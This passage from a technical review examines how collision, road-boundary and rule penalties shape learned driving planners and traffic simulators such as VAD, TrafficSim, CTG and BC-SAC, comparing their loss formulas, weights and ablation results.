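| M0 | Imitation only | 11 | 0.105 |
| M0a | M0 plus penalties and random mistakes | 38 | 0.023 |
| M1 | M0a plus an attention module | 39 | 0.021 |
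| M2 | M1 plus mistakes from the policy's own driving | 49 | 0.015 |
| M3 | M2 plus rule-based correction at run time | 66 | 0.133 |

The biggest improvement came between M0 and M0a, but that step introduced the penalties and the random mistakes together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. The step from M1 to M2 is easier to interpret because the penalties stayed the same. Ten more scenarios succeeded once the training data included the policy's own errors.

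The comfort score measures how common the car's combinations of turning rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are in human driving, so it is a crude measure of realism. It fell by nearly 80% from M0 to M0a. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the altered training data. That is plausible, since the altered paths contain swerves that people rarely make, but the penalties were added in the same step and may also have contributed.

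Many of M2's remaining failures were for speeding or not reaching the destination, which no penalty covered. The paper suggests adding a loss for each. M3 instead passes the network's path to a conventional optimiser, which follows it as closely as hard limits on obstacles, lanes and traffic lights allow. This raised the number of scenarios passed to 66 and restored comfort. The same optimiser passed 62 when it followed the centre of the lane instead of the network's path, so using the network's path added four passes.

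### VAD: distances in place of drawings

VAD measures distances and needs no picture. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, describe a planner that takes camera images, predicts the map as a set of lines and other road users' movements as paths, and plans the next three seconds. Its imitation loss is the absolute difference between the planned and human positions. Three further terms, each averaged over the planned time steps, apply during training:

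- Collision: max(0, 1.5 m − d_side) + max(0, 3.0 m − d_length), where the two distances run sideways and lengthwise to the nearest road user within 3 m.
- Road boundary: max(0, 1.0 m − d_edge), where d_edge is the distance to the nearest boundary line.
- Lane direction: the angle between the planned direction of travel and the nearest lane divider within 2 m.

The paper's "constraints" are penalties, because nothing enforces them when the car drives. The first two work like the clearance penalty in *Lao Siji* and are zero outside their margins. The direction term has no margin, so a lane change that moves the car 3.5 m sideways over 40 m, an average angle of about 5°, incurs a penalty even if the human driver made the same move.

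VAD's collision term uses only the most likely future for each road user. If a cyclist has a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance of turning across the car's path, the term leaves out the turn. *PPAD* (2023) keeps VAD's boundary and direction terms but computes the collision term for every predicted future and weights each by its probability, so the turn would have a weight of 40%.

The ablation used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, each about 20 seconds long. Without the three terms, VAD had an average displacement error of 0.76 m and a collision rate of 0.28%. With all three, the figures were 0.72 m and 0.22%. The collision term alone reduced the collision rate to 0.26%, and either of the two map terms alone reduced it to about 0.25%. Oddly, the collision term helped least, but the differences between single terms are only one or two in 10,000.

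The full set of penalties therefore improved fidelity slightly, whereas the penalty in the parked-car example reduced it. One likely reason is that the human drivers in the recordings mostly kept to the road and away from other cars, so the penalties and the imitation loss usually favoured the same paths.

This was an open-loop test. Jiang and colleagues also drove the complete model in the CARLA simulator, where it scored 64 points on short routes, against 55 for an earlier camera-based planner. They did not repeat the ablation there, so they did not test whether the three terms prevent crashes when VAD is driving.

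### What the nuScenes scores can show

Researchers soon criticized the open-loop scores themselves. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. A small network that received only the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left" had an average displacement error of 0.35 m and a collision rate of 0.37%. A version of VAD that received both the car's motion and camera images scored 0.37 m and 0.33%.

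They then blanked all the cameras on that VAD model. It could no longer detect any vehicles or lane lines, yet its displacement error rose only to 0.46 m and its collision rate to 0.54%. A planner that performs this well without camera input is mostly continuing its current motion. Scores that change so little when the cameras are blanked are a poor test of whether a penalty has taught the planner to avoid hazards.

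This criticism applies less directly to VAD, because its main results came from a version that did not feed the car's motion to the planning module. But Li and colleagues point out that the motion still entered through an earlier stage of the network. When they removed it there too, displacement error rose from 0.72 m to 1.25 m.

The collision rate also depends heavily on how it is computed. For the same VAD model, Jiang and colleagues reported 0.22%, *PPAD* obtained 0.42% with the scoring rules of UniAD, an earlier planner, and Li and colleagues obtained 0.54% with a finer grid for detecting overlaps. These differences are several times larger than the 0.06-point improvement from VAD's three penalties. The ablation's rows can still be compared with each other because they all use one method, but collision rates from different papers should not be ranked together.

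Li and colleagues proposed an additional measure, the share of plans that cross a road boundary. VAD's share was 2.72% and UniAD's was 1.72%, although VAD had been trained with a boundary penalty. The new measure is also flawed, because a planner can score better by barely moving. When they set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and its share fell to 1.23%.

The same measure showed that penalising only one infraction can make another more common. UniAD normally adjusts its planned path before use, moving it away from where it predicts other road users will be. This step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised boundary crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, because the adjustment did not account for the road edge.

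VAD's developers have since tested a later planner more broadly. In *VADv2*, Jiang and colleagues report closed-loop results on two CARLA benchmarks, as well as results on NAVSIM. These results partly meet the demand for more varied evaluation, but they do not show what effect the original three penalties had.

### Which shape stands for the car

The designer of a distance penalty has to choose which part of the car to measure from. VAD measures from the car's centre to the road boundary. If a car 2 m wide drives parallel to the edge with its centre 0.8 m inside, its side is 0.2 m outside the road. A penalty that began only when the centre left the road would be zero. VAD's 1 m margin accounts for the half of the car's width that measuring from the centre leaves out, so its penalty is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

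For a car of this width, though, the half-width takes up the whole margin, leaving none for a car at an angle. Suppose the car is 4.8 m long, has its centre 1.2 m inside the edge and points 10° towards it. Its front corner is then 2.4 × sin 10° + 1.0 × cos 10° = 1.4 m nearer the edge than its centre, so the corner is 0.2 m off the road, yet VAD's boundary penalty is zero. Turning and swerving produce such angles, which may be one reason VAD crossed boundaries as often as it did.

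VAD's collision term has a similar gap if it also measures distance between centres, as its formula suggests. Two cars of this length that touch nose to tail have their centres 4.8 m apart. The term ignores anything beyond 3 m, so it would apply only once the cars overlapped by 1.8 m.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SilentWAM*, a planner from the robotaxi company Zoox, penalise the corners. At each planned waypoint, and halfway between each pair, the program places the car's outline in its direction of travel and finds the corner farthest outside the drivable area. The penalty is that distance, averaged over all the points:

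L_foot = average over points of max over corners of Φ(corner)

Φ is the distance outside the drivable area and is zero inside it. This gives 0.2 for both the parallel car and the angled car, whereas VAD gives 0.2 for the parallel car and zero for the angled one. The halfway points matter because the waypoints are half a second apart, which is 5 m at 36 km/h, and a corner of the car can cross a kerb between them.

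Corners are less suitable for checking collisions with small objects, since a post can hit the middle of a bumper without coming near a corner. SilentWAM uses them only for the road edge. Its driving score on NAVSIM rose from 91.1 to 92.0 after its final training stages, but one of those stages was post-training on simulator scores, and the paper does not report how much of the gain came from the corner penalty.

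A circle is simpler for a compact robot. In *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measure clearance from the centre of a small wheeled robot and require 0.35 m, which covers its radius and a buffer. A circle large enough to cover the corners of a 4.8 m car would need a radius of 2.6 m, so the car would incur a penalty whenever it drove down a lane 3.5 m wide.

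### Weights that do not compare

Recent papers give very different weights for their penalties. Patapati and Srinivasan (2025), in *Early Goal-Guided Multi-Scale Fusion for Real-Time Vision–Language Driving*, present NovaDrive, which predicts a steering angle and a speed. Its objective is

L = squared error in steering and speed + 0.1 · L_smooth + 0.05 · L_coll

The smoothness term penalises abrupt changes in either output. The collision term simulates the next second of driving and adds a penalty if the car would hit something. As described, this is a yes-or-no check, so it has the same gradient problem as the filled rectangle. The paper does not explain how training gets around this problem.

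Sharma and colleagues give imitation a weight of 1 and collision risk a weight of 10. Their robot has a single camera, and a collision model estimates how likely each possible set of movements is to bring it too close to an obstacle. The penalty is the amount by which this risk score exceeds 0.005. They train the collision model first and then freeze it, because training the policy could otherwise lower the penalty by making the collision model worse at detecting danger. This can happen wherever a penalty depends on predictions that the same training can change.

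Penalty weights can't be compared directly across these systems, because a weight has meaning only in relation to the units and averaging of the loss terms it balances. SilentWAM's weight of 8 on its corner penalty, which concerns the road edge, is slightly lower than the robot's collision weight and over a hundred times NovaDrive's, but these ratios don't show how much each penalty matters.

Suppose SilentWAM plans a path that stays 0.2 m to the right of the human's, with a corner of the car 0.2 m outside the road throughout. The imitation loss sums the errors at eight waypoints, which gives 1.6. The corner penalty is an average, 0.2, and its weight of 8 brings it to 1.6 as well. The weight largely cancels the difference between a sum and an average, so a metre off the road adds about as much to the loss as a metre of imitation error.

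If the robot drives 0.2 m to one side of its demonstration and comes within 0.28 m of a box, its imitation loss is 0.2²/2 = 0.02, because the loss averages squared errors over two coordinates. The clearance is a fifth less than the required 0.35 m, and the collision model is trained to give that shortfall a risk score of at least 0.12. At a score of 0.12, the weighted penalty is 10 × (0.12 − 0.005) = 1.15, more than fifty times the imitation loss. A weight of 10 on this risk score is far stronger than a weight of 8 on SilentWAM's corners.

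For NovaDrive, even this calculation is impossible without knowing the unit of the steering angle. The squared error is about 3,300 times larger in degrees than in radians, so a collision weight of 0.05 could have a substantial or negligible effect.

The form of the imitation loss matters as well. Suppose a human drove with the car's centre 0.8 m from the road edge, inside VAD's 1 m margin, and the planner can choose its own distance m. With absolute error, as in VAD, the cost is

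|m − 0.8| + λ · (1.0 − m)

for m up to 1.0. If λ is 0.9, the best choice is to stay at 0.8 m, as if there were no penalty. If λ is 1.1, the best choice is to move all the way to 1.0 m. With squared error there is no such switch, and a weight of only 0.2 moves the car halfway, to 0.9 m. Doubling a weight can therefore have no effect in one planner and a large effect in another.

An ablation could show a penalty's effect regardless of its units, but these papers do not isolate their collision terms. NovaDrive's ablation removes the smoothness term, which lowered path efficiency from 0.66 to 0.59 and the success rate from 84% to 83%. The full model had a collision rate of 1.2%, compared with 2.6% for an earlier system, but Patapati and Srinivasan attribute the improvement mainly to map information, and the car also has a separate collision monitor. On the real robot, Sharma and colleagues recorded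 collisions in 0 to 7% of runs in three obstacle courses, compared with 23 to 70% for an earlier planner that also had a learned collision model. Their ablations change the optimiser's starting point and the cost weights it uses while driving, but keep the training penalty.

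## TrafficSim: a collision penalty for a whole scene of simulated drivers

The planners discussed so far each control one car. To test such a planner in closed loop, engineers also need a way to control the other cars. The simplest is to replay a recording, so that every other car repeats what its driver did. This works until the planner departs from the recorded drive, because the replayed cars can't brake for it.

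### Crashes that the planner did not cause

*SimNet* (2021) compares replayed traffic with traffic driven by a learned policy, and finds that replay both causes false collisions and hides real faults. When the planner drove slightly slower than the human had, the replayed car behind ran into it. The planner had also learned to wait at an intersection until the car behind it moved slightly. In replay that car always moved as recorded, so the planner set off. When the car behind could react, it stayed put and the planner kept waiting.

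In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car turns, changes lane or brakes differently from the recording. With replayed traffic, another car collided with the tested car in 83% of them. They selected the scenarios to provoke conflict, so ordinary tests would produce fewer crashes.

The nuPlan simulator uses a simple formula to make traffic react. The formula, called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), this reduces false collisions and lets scenarios run for longer. But a planner also has to cope with drivers who make U-turns or edge past a van that has stopped in the road, and IDM cars don't do this because they follow their lanes.

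A policy trained on human driving can produce such manoeuvres, but it also makes mistakes. If a simulated driver rams the tested car, the crash may count against the planner. If two simulated cars crash further ahead, they block the road, and the rest of the run tests the planner in a situation it would hardly ever meet. Because a scene contains many cars, even a low crash rate per car spoils many runs. Suppose 2% of cars crash during a run, each crash involves two cars and the crashes are independent. About a quarter of runs with 30 cars will then contain a crash.

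### Training on the policy's own traffic

*TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem with closed-loop training and a collision penalty. The researchers, from Uber's self-driving division and the University of Toronto, trained the model on 25-second recordings from several North American cities.

TrafficSim starts from three seconds of recorded traffic. Every half second, one network takes the map, the traffic lights and the recent path of every car as input, and plans the next five seconds for all the cars together. The simulator carries out the first half second of the plans, and the network then plans again from the new positions. A 12-second run repeats this cycle 24 times.

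Every operation in this loop is differentiable, so if two cars overlap ten seconds into a run, training can trace the overlap back through the simulated positions to a decision one driver made at two seconds, and adjust the network. ChauffeurNet needed random perturbations to expose its policy to mistakes, and the Feedback Synthesizer collected the policy's errors in a separate round. TrafficSim's policy makes its errors during training, so the penalty always applies to its current mistakes.

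The same starting scene can develop in several ways, but the recording contains only one. TrafficSim therefore draws random numbers that represent the drivers' intentions, such as who will yield, and turns them into plans for all the drivers. During training, it makes some draws using the recorded future, and the imitation loss compares the resulting plans with that future. It makes other draws without access to the future, as in a real simulation, and the collision penalty applies to the resulting plans. A further term in the imitation loss keeps the two kinds of draw similar.

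This arrangement eases the conflict that ChauffeurNet handled with imitation dropout, where both losses acted on the same predicted box. TrafficSim can apply the collision penalty to a plan in which a driver yields, even though the recorded driver went first, without also penalizing the plan for differing from the recording. The two losses still train the same network, so they can affect each other indirectly.

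### Five circles for each car

To compute the penalty, TrafficSim covers each car with five circles. For each pair of cars i and j, it finds the two circles that are closest to each other, one from each car, and measures the distance d between their centres. If the circles have radii r_i and r_j, the penalty for the pair at one time step is

L_pair = 1 − d / (r_i + r_j) if d is at most r_i + r_j, and 0 otherwise

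With radii of 1 m and centres 1.5 m apart, the penalty is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. If the cars move 0.1 m further apart, it falls to 0.20. It is 1 when the circles coincide and 0 when they only touch, so it has no safety margin beyond the circles.

Five circles fit a car much better than the single circle that suits a small robot. With a radius of 1 m and centres 0.7 m apart, they follow the sides of a car 4.8 m long and 2 m wide to within about 6 cm. The car's corners lie 0.4 m outside the end circles, so two cars can collide at the corners without any penalty.

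The full collision loss at simulation step t adds up L_pair over the planned time steps for each pair, limits the result, and averages over the N cars in the scene:

L_collision = (1/N²) · Σ over pairs of min(1, Σ over planned steps of L_pair)

This formula has "min" where both the preprint and the conference version print "max", which is almost certainly a mistake. With "max", the loss would be 1 both for a pair whose overlaps add up to 0.5 and for a pair that never touched. According to the preprint's appendix, the loss is zero when no circles overlap, which is only possible with "min".

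The corrected formula would do the least to reduce the longest and deepest overlaps, because it limits each pair's summed penalty to 1. If two cars have a pair penalty of 0.25 at each of five planned steps, the sum is 1.25 and the loss is 1. Moving them 5 cm farther apart lowers the sum to 1.125, but the loss is still 1, so training gets no signal to separate them.

The strength of the penalty is also unclear. Suo and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 to bring it to a similar scale to the imitation loss. But the paper's formulas sum the imitation loss over all cars and planned steps, while they average the penalty over all pairs of cars. In a scene with 30 cars, one pair with a summed overlap of 0.5 would contribute about 0.00001 after scaling, far less than ordinary imitation errors would. The code presumably averages the losses differently from the formulas.

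### A weight that shifts during the run

The balance between the two losses changes as the simulation proceeds:

L = Σ over t of [λ(t) · L_imit + (1 − λ(t)) · L_collision]

The weight λ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 at eight seconds, where the recorded future ends. At two seconds the imitation loss has a weight of 0.75 and the penalty 0.25. At four seconds they have equal weights, and from eight to twelve seconds only the penalty remains. (The appendix's formula for λ has the opposite slip, with "min" where the description requires "max".)

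The recording becomes a worse guide well before it ends. Suppose a recorded driver turned left ahead of an oncoming car, but the simulated driver waits for that car to pass. After one second, the simulated and recorded cars are still close together. After six seconds, the recorded car is far down the side street, and a loss that pulls the simulated car towards it penalises a reasonable decision to wait. Checking whether two cars overlap, however, is as easy at eleven seconds as at one.

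In the last four seconds, nothing in the loss rewards human-like driving, so cars could reduce the penalty by stopping or driving off the road. The imitation loss in the early seconds prevents this, because the same network drives throughout the run and the behaviour it learns from those seconds carries over to the later ones. Suo and colleagues report that other decreasing functions gave similar results, so the exact schedule seems to matter little.

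### How much the penalty added

TrafficSim tests the components of its method by simulating 12 seconds of traffic 15 times from each starting scene. The collision rate is the share of cars that collide during a run. A car violates a rule when it leaves the permitted road area or disobeys a traffic light.

| Training | Steps planned ahead | Collision rate | Rule violations | Average displacement error |
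|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 1 | 5.92% | 10.19% | 1.04 m |
| Open loop | 10 | 2.32% | 3.43% | 1.29 m |
| Closed loop | 1 | 1.28% | 3.30% | 0.88 m |
| Closed loop | 10 | 0.60% | 3.02% | 0.84 m |
| Closed loop with collision penalty | 10 | 0.50% | 2.77% | 0.85 m |

For the policy that plans ten steps ahead, closed-loop training cut the collision rate from 2.32% to 0.60%, and adding the penalty cut it to 0.50%. The penalty contributed about one twentieth of the total improvement of 1.82 percentage points, so TrafficSim is mainly evidence for training a policy on the consequences of its own actions.

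That share depends partly on the order of the steps. Few collisions remained when the penalty was added, and it removed a sixth of them. Suo and colleagues did not try the penalty with open-loop training, where it might have removed more. They also report no repeated training runs, so some of the small difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The penalty barely affected fidelity. Average displacement error rose by a centimetre, and the error of the best of the 15 runs fell by a centimetre. Rule violations fell from 3.02% to 2.77%, although the penalty covers only collisions. Suo and colleagues left map-based penalties to future work.

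The collision rates probably understate how often cars touch. Labelled boxes are slightly larger than the real vehicles, so some boxes overlap even in the recordings. The measure therefore counts a collision only when the overlap exceeds 10% of the area the two boxes cover together. If two cars of 4.8 by 2 m were in line, the rear one would have to run almost 0.9 m into the front one before a collision counted. The penalty has no such tolerance, so it can push apart two cars whose boxes overlap only because they are too large.

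TrafficSim also tried ChauffeurNet's perturbations without its penalties, by applying them to an open-loop prediction model. This raised the model's collision rate from 2.90% to 3.78% and its rule violations from 4.37% to 8.23%. Here, training on random mistakes was a poor substitute for training on the policy's own mistakes, at least without a penalty.

### Human drivers break the rules too

Suo and colleagues found a rule-violation rate of 1.26% in the recorded human traffic. The rate was 2.77% for TrafficSim, more than twice the human rate, and 0.25% for IDM's cars, a fifth of the human rate.

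IDM had the fewest violations in the comparison, but even the best of its 15 runs was 3.03 m from the recording on average, compared with 0.57 m for TrafficSim. It was also less useful for training. A planner trained on IDM traffic collided in 22% of recorded scenes, compared with 11% for planners trained on TrafficSim's traffic or on the same amount of real data. These were open-loop tests, so they don't show how the planners would drive, but they suggest that traffic with few violations can still be a poor imitation of real traffic.

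A penalty on rule violations pushes a simulator's violation rate towards zero. For a simulator at 2.77%, this also brings the rate closer to the human rate of 1.26% at first. Below 1.26%, further reductions make the simulated drivers more law-abiding than the people they represent. A planner tested among them would rarely encounter a driver who runs a red light, so its test results could look better than its performance on the road.

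TrafficSim's measure of violations adds to the problem. It derives the area where each car may drive from the lanes that the map connects to the car's starting point, so a U-turn that doesn't follow these connections would appear to count as a violation. Suo and colleagues want a simulator to reproduce U-turns, but a strong penalty on this measure could remove these U-turns along with the dangerous driving.

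Penalising collisions causes less trouble, because real drivers crash so rarely that zero is close to the human rate. A penalty that starts well before contact, as VAD's does, can still make simulated drivers more cautious than people. Training could stop penalising violations once they fall to the human rate, but the simulated drivers might still break different rules from the ones people break. Later work tries other approaches, such as a formal limit on infractions or benchmarks that compare whole distributions of behaviour.

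### Correcting the plans during the simulation

Because TrafficSim plans five seconds ahead, a simulator can also check the plans for collisions and revise them before the cars move. Suo and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Both check the next 2.5 seconds and leave the trained network unchanged.

The first method, rejection sampling, discards any set of plans that contains a collision and draws another, up to ten times. If there are still too few collision-free plans, the simulator uses the ones with the lowest collision loss. The second method, gradient optimisation, keeps the draw but adjusts its random numbers in five small steps, each in the direction that reduces the collision loss. Changing these numbers instead of the cars' positions keeps the plans close to what the network would normally produce.

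| Correction | Collision rate | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 2.77% |
| Rejection sampling | 0.33% | 3.01% |
| Gradient optimisation | 0.12% | 3.00% |

Gradient optimisation removed about three quarters of the remaining collisions, a larger reduction than the same penalty achieved in training. One likely reason is that training must find one set of network parameters for all scenes, while a correction during the simulation can focus on the two cars about to collide. The correction requires extra computation at every step.

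Both methods raised rule violations by about a quarter of a percentage point, which cancelled the improvement that came with the training penalty. The correction accounts only for other cars, so it can prevent a crash by sending a car off the road. UniAD's adjustment of its planned path had the same side effect, but larger. Displacement error at the end of the path was the same to the nearest centimetre, which is plausible if the corrections affected few cars.

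In all these tests, TrafficSim drove every car in the scene. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a simulator can coordinate the tested car with the others to avoid a crash. In real use, an outside planner drives the tested car and may do something the simulator did not predict. TrafficSim's 0.12% therefore doesn't measure how often its drivers would hit a car controlled by the planner under test, and those collisions are the most likely to spoil the result.

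### Guided diffusion

Later simulators correct traffic as they generate it. In *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model, CTG, on human driving without a penalty for breaking rules. To produce a plan, CTG starts with random accelerations and turning rates and refines them in 100 steps. After each step, a program scores how well the resulting paths satisfy a chosen rule, such as keeping a minimum distance between cars, and adjusts the plan to raise the score. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps it from overwhelming the network's output. CTG generates several plans this way and uses the one that best satisfies the rule.

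Zhong and colleagues measured realism by comparing the distributions of acceleration and jerk for the simulated cars with those in the recordings. The deviation is zero if the distributions match. They also recorded a failure rate, the share of cars that collided or left the road within 20 seconds.

| Rule | Rule violation, without and with guidance | Deviation from human driving | Failure rate |
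|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 30% → 27% |
| No off-road driving | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 30% → 46% |
| Speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 30% → 17% |

Guidance against collisions reduced them but made the cars move less like those of human drivers. Guidance against leaving the road did little to keep cars on it and raised the overall failure rate by half, presumably because cars that stayed on the road hit each other more often. The speed limit improved all three measures. Slower cars have more time to avoid each other, and the limit in each scene came from the speeds of the cars in it, so following it did not require unusual speeds.

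In the same study, Zhong and colleagues partially checked TrafficSim by training their own version on nuScenes and optimising its random numbers to better satisfy the collision rule. The collision measure fell from 0.140 to 0.075, and the deviation from human driving fell from 1.54 to 1.06. Correction during a simulation can therefore improve realism when the uncorrected traffic is far from human driving.

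A more recent system, described by Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, penalises collisions and off-road driving together. It starts from paths suggested by a prediction model instead of pure noise, which reduces the refinement steps to five. In 500 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, guidance with both penalties cut the share of cars that collided from 4.83% to 4.02% and the share that left the road from 3.27% to 2.46%. It also increased planning time from 91 to 129 milliseconds per step.

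The deviation from human driving rose from 0.46 to 0.51, a small difference given that the unguided figure had a standard deviation of 0.11 across random seeds. With 25 refinement steps instead of five, guidance raised the deviation more, from 0.50 to 0.69. The guided collision rate was also higher than with five steps, at 4.69%.

About 4% of cars still collided in the best guided runs. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* notes that steering a diffusion model towards avoiding collisions makes them less likely but cannot rule them out.

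Guidance also lets engineers change the objective without retraining the network. To create harder tests, Phoolari and colleagues reversed the guidance for some cars to steer them into the tested car. As the reversed guidance was strengthened, the share of runs in which an attacking car and the tested car collided rose from 19% to 48%. The attacking cars also left the road more often, with the rate rising from 2.8% to 5.8%, and the deviation from human driving grew from 0.53 to 0.66.

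## BC-SAC: the penalty as a reward learned in simulation

TrafficSim could trace a crash back to an earlier decision only because every operation in its simulator was differentiable and its penalty changed smoothly as two cars moved apart. Many simulators are not differentiable, and some infractions, such as running a red light, either happen or don't, so a penalty for them doesn't change smoothly. Reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients through the simulator or the penalty. The policy tries varied actions, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

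Suppose a run past the parked car scores −1 if the policy's car hits it and 0 otherwise. Like a count of collisions, this score gives ordinary gradient training no useful gradient. But if the policy passes wide with probability q and otherwise passes close and crashes, its expected score is −(1 − q), which rises smoothly with q. Training can estimate the slope by comparing runs, without knowing how the collision depends on the car's position.

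A reward also applies in any situation the policy reaches, even one that no human driver was ever in. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a cloned policy that failed behind a slowing car. The moments before a stop were rare in its training data, so it never learned to brake and avoid the car. Training in simulation produced that response through trial and error.

According to *OPTED* (2026), reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and each step takes a lot of computation if the simulator has to render what the car's sensors would record.

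### An actor and a critic

In December 2022, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley presented BC-SAC in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. The method adds a reward to behaviour cloning, and they believed it was the first to combine the two in automated driving using large amounts of real human driving. The policy receives the positions of other vehicles, the road layout, the traffic lights and the route, so the simulator does not have to render images.

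The second half of the name stands for soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. Training pulls this estimate towards

R(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the actor's next action. After a simulated crash, the critic's estimate falls for the moment just before it, then for the moment before that. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. An extra bonus for randomness, the "soft" part, keeps it trying alternatives.

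The discount factor γ, which is 0.92 in BC-SAC, makes later rewards count for less. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate at which the driving data was recorded, a penalty one second ahead counts for 29% of its value and a penalty two seconds ahead for 8%. The critic therefore gives little weight to later penalties, although even a heavily discounted penalty can decide between two actions whose values are otherwise close.

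BC-SAC trains the actor to maximise

(expected sum of γᵗ · R) + λ · (average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the human's action. The second term is behaviour cloning. Here λ multiplies imitation instead of the penalty, so a larger λ means closer copying. In practice, training alternates between the two terms, with eight updates for the reward to every one for imitation.

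Lu and colleagues intend the imitation term and the reward to guide the policy together in familiar situations, and the reward alone to guide it where there are no demonstrations. The imitation term applies only to recorded situations. RTR, a later system, addresses this limitation by also imitating in closed loop.

### Two rewards with a one-metre margin

The collision reward depends on the gap d between the car and the nearest other vehicle, measured between their closest points:

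R_collision = min(d − 1.0 m, 0)

A gap of 0.4 m scores −0.6, and a gap of a metre or more scores 0. The off-road reward uses e, the distance past the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road:

R_offroad = −1.0 m − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

A car 0.3 m inside the edge has e = −0.3 and scores −0.7. A car 1.5 m inside would score +0.5, but the upper limit reduces this to 0. The total reward is the sum of the two terms, so it is never positive and works as a penalty.

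These formulas have some odd consequences. Vehicles that touch have a gap of zero however hard they hit, so a graze and a head-on crash both score −1 at that moment, only 0.1 lower than passing with a 0.1 m gap. A car a metre or more off the road scores −2 at each moment, twice the penalty for hitting another vehicle.

The reward also penalises the human driver's safe pass at 0.4 m. If both cars are 4.8 m long, they are at least partly side by side for 9.6 m. At 5 m/s and 15 steps a second, this takes 29 steps, and the penalty totals about 17 points before discounting. Waiting a metre or more behind the parked car scores 0, the highest possible score. The reward doesn't encourage the car to drive on, so BC-SAC, like ChauffeurNet, depends on imitation for that.

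### Fewer failures in the hardest scenes

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Because most driving is uneventful, Lu and colleagues ranked the segments by difficulty. A classifier estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss when it drove the segment in simulation. Other road users repeated their recorded movements. A run failed if the policy's car touched another object or left the road. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds.

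The comparison focuses on policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments, which gave the best results overall. The adversarial imitation method trains in closed loop, with a learned discriminator that scores how human-like the driving is and no explicit penalty. Progress is the distance travelled along the route divided by the distance the human driver travelled.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
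|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 40% less often than the policy trained on the reward alone. That test set had about 1,200 segments, so the gap between BC-SAC and adversarial imitation is about 20 failures for each trained policy. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.31 percentage points for BC-SAC and 0.95 for adversarial imitation. BC-SAC is probably safer than adversarial imitation in these scenes, but how much safer is uncertain.

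The clearest comparison is between BC-SAC and training with the reward alone, because the two used the same network and settings apart from the imitation updates. Adding imitation reduced failures and restored much of the lost progress. The effect of adding the reward to cloning is harder to isolate because the two policies also produced actions differently. The cloned policy chose from 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC could output any value within the allowed range.

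Across all scenarios, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, by a margin similar to the spread between seeds. BC-SAC's advantage was therefore limited to difficult scenes. BC-SAC also failed more often across all scenarios than in the hardest tenth, although the two test sets come from different recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

### The price in progress

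BC-SAC covered 87.6% of the human's distance, while the cloned policy covered 98.1%. If a human drives 100 m in ten seconds, BC-SAC falls about 12 m short on average and the cloned policy about 2 m. The reduction in distance is too small to explain by itself why failures halved in the hardest scenes, but driving more slowly also leaves more time to react.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless state that they improved safety without compromising on human-like behaviour. As evidence, they compare how often each policy used particular accelerations and steering angles. The policy trained on the reward alone often used extreme values, which made it swerve and accelerate abruptly, whereas BC-SAC's actions resembled those in the recordings. This supports the claim for individual actions but does not show that BC-SAC takes them at the right time. BC-SAC regularly falls 12 m behind in ten seconds, so it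 does not drive like the people it copied.

The loss of progress also depended on the training data. Trained on all segments, BC-SAC covered 95.3% of the human's distance but failed in 3.72% of the hardest scenes. Training on only the hardest 1% reduced progress to 75%. The standard deviations across seeds were 9 and 17 points, so some training runs must have produced much slower drivers than others.

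Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress significantly increased progress without a major loss of safety, but a large one made performance worse. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method that adjusts paths from planners such as VAD while the car drives. Without its progress term, the method recorded two collisions on 36 routes instead of ten, but it completed only 58% of the route on average, and the paper reports a substantial loss of forward motion.

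Training on demonstrations can also make a planner drive more slowly when there is no hazard. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) created scenes in which a pedestrian, cyclist or car emerges from behind an obstacle, and trained an existing planner on examples of safe avoidance. In new scenes of this kind where the planner had time to react, the rate of collisions with the emerging road user fell by 54.8 percentage points. When the researchers removed the hazard, the retrained planner travelled 12.7 m less in eight seconds than it had before training, apparently because it had become more cautious in general.

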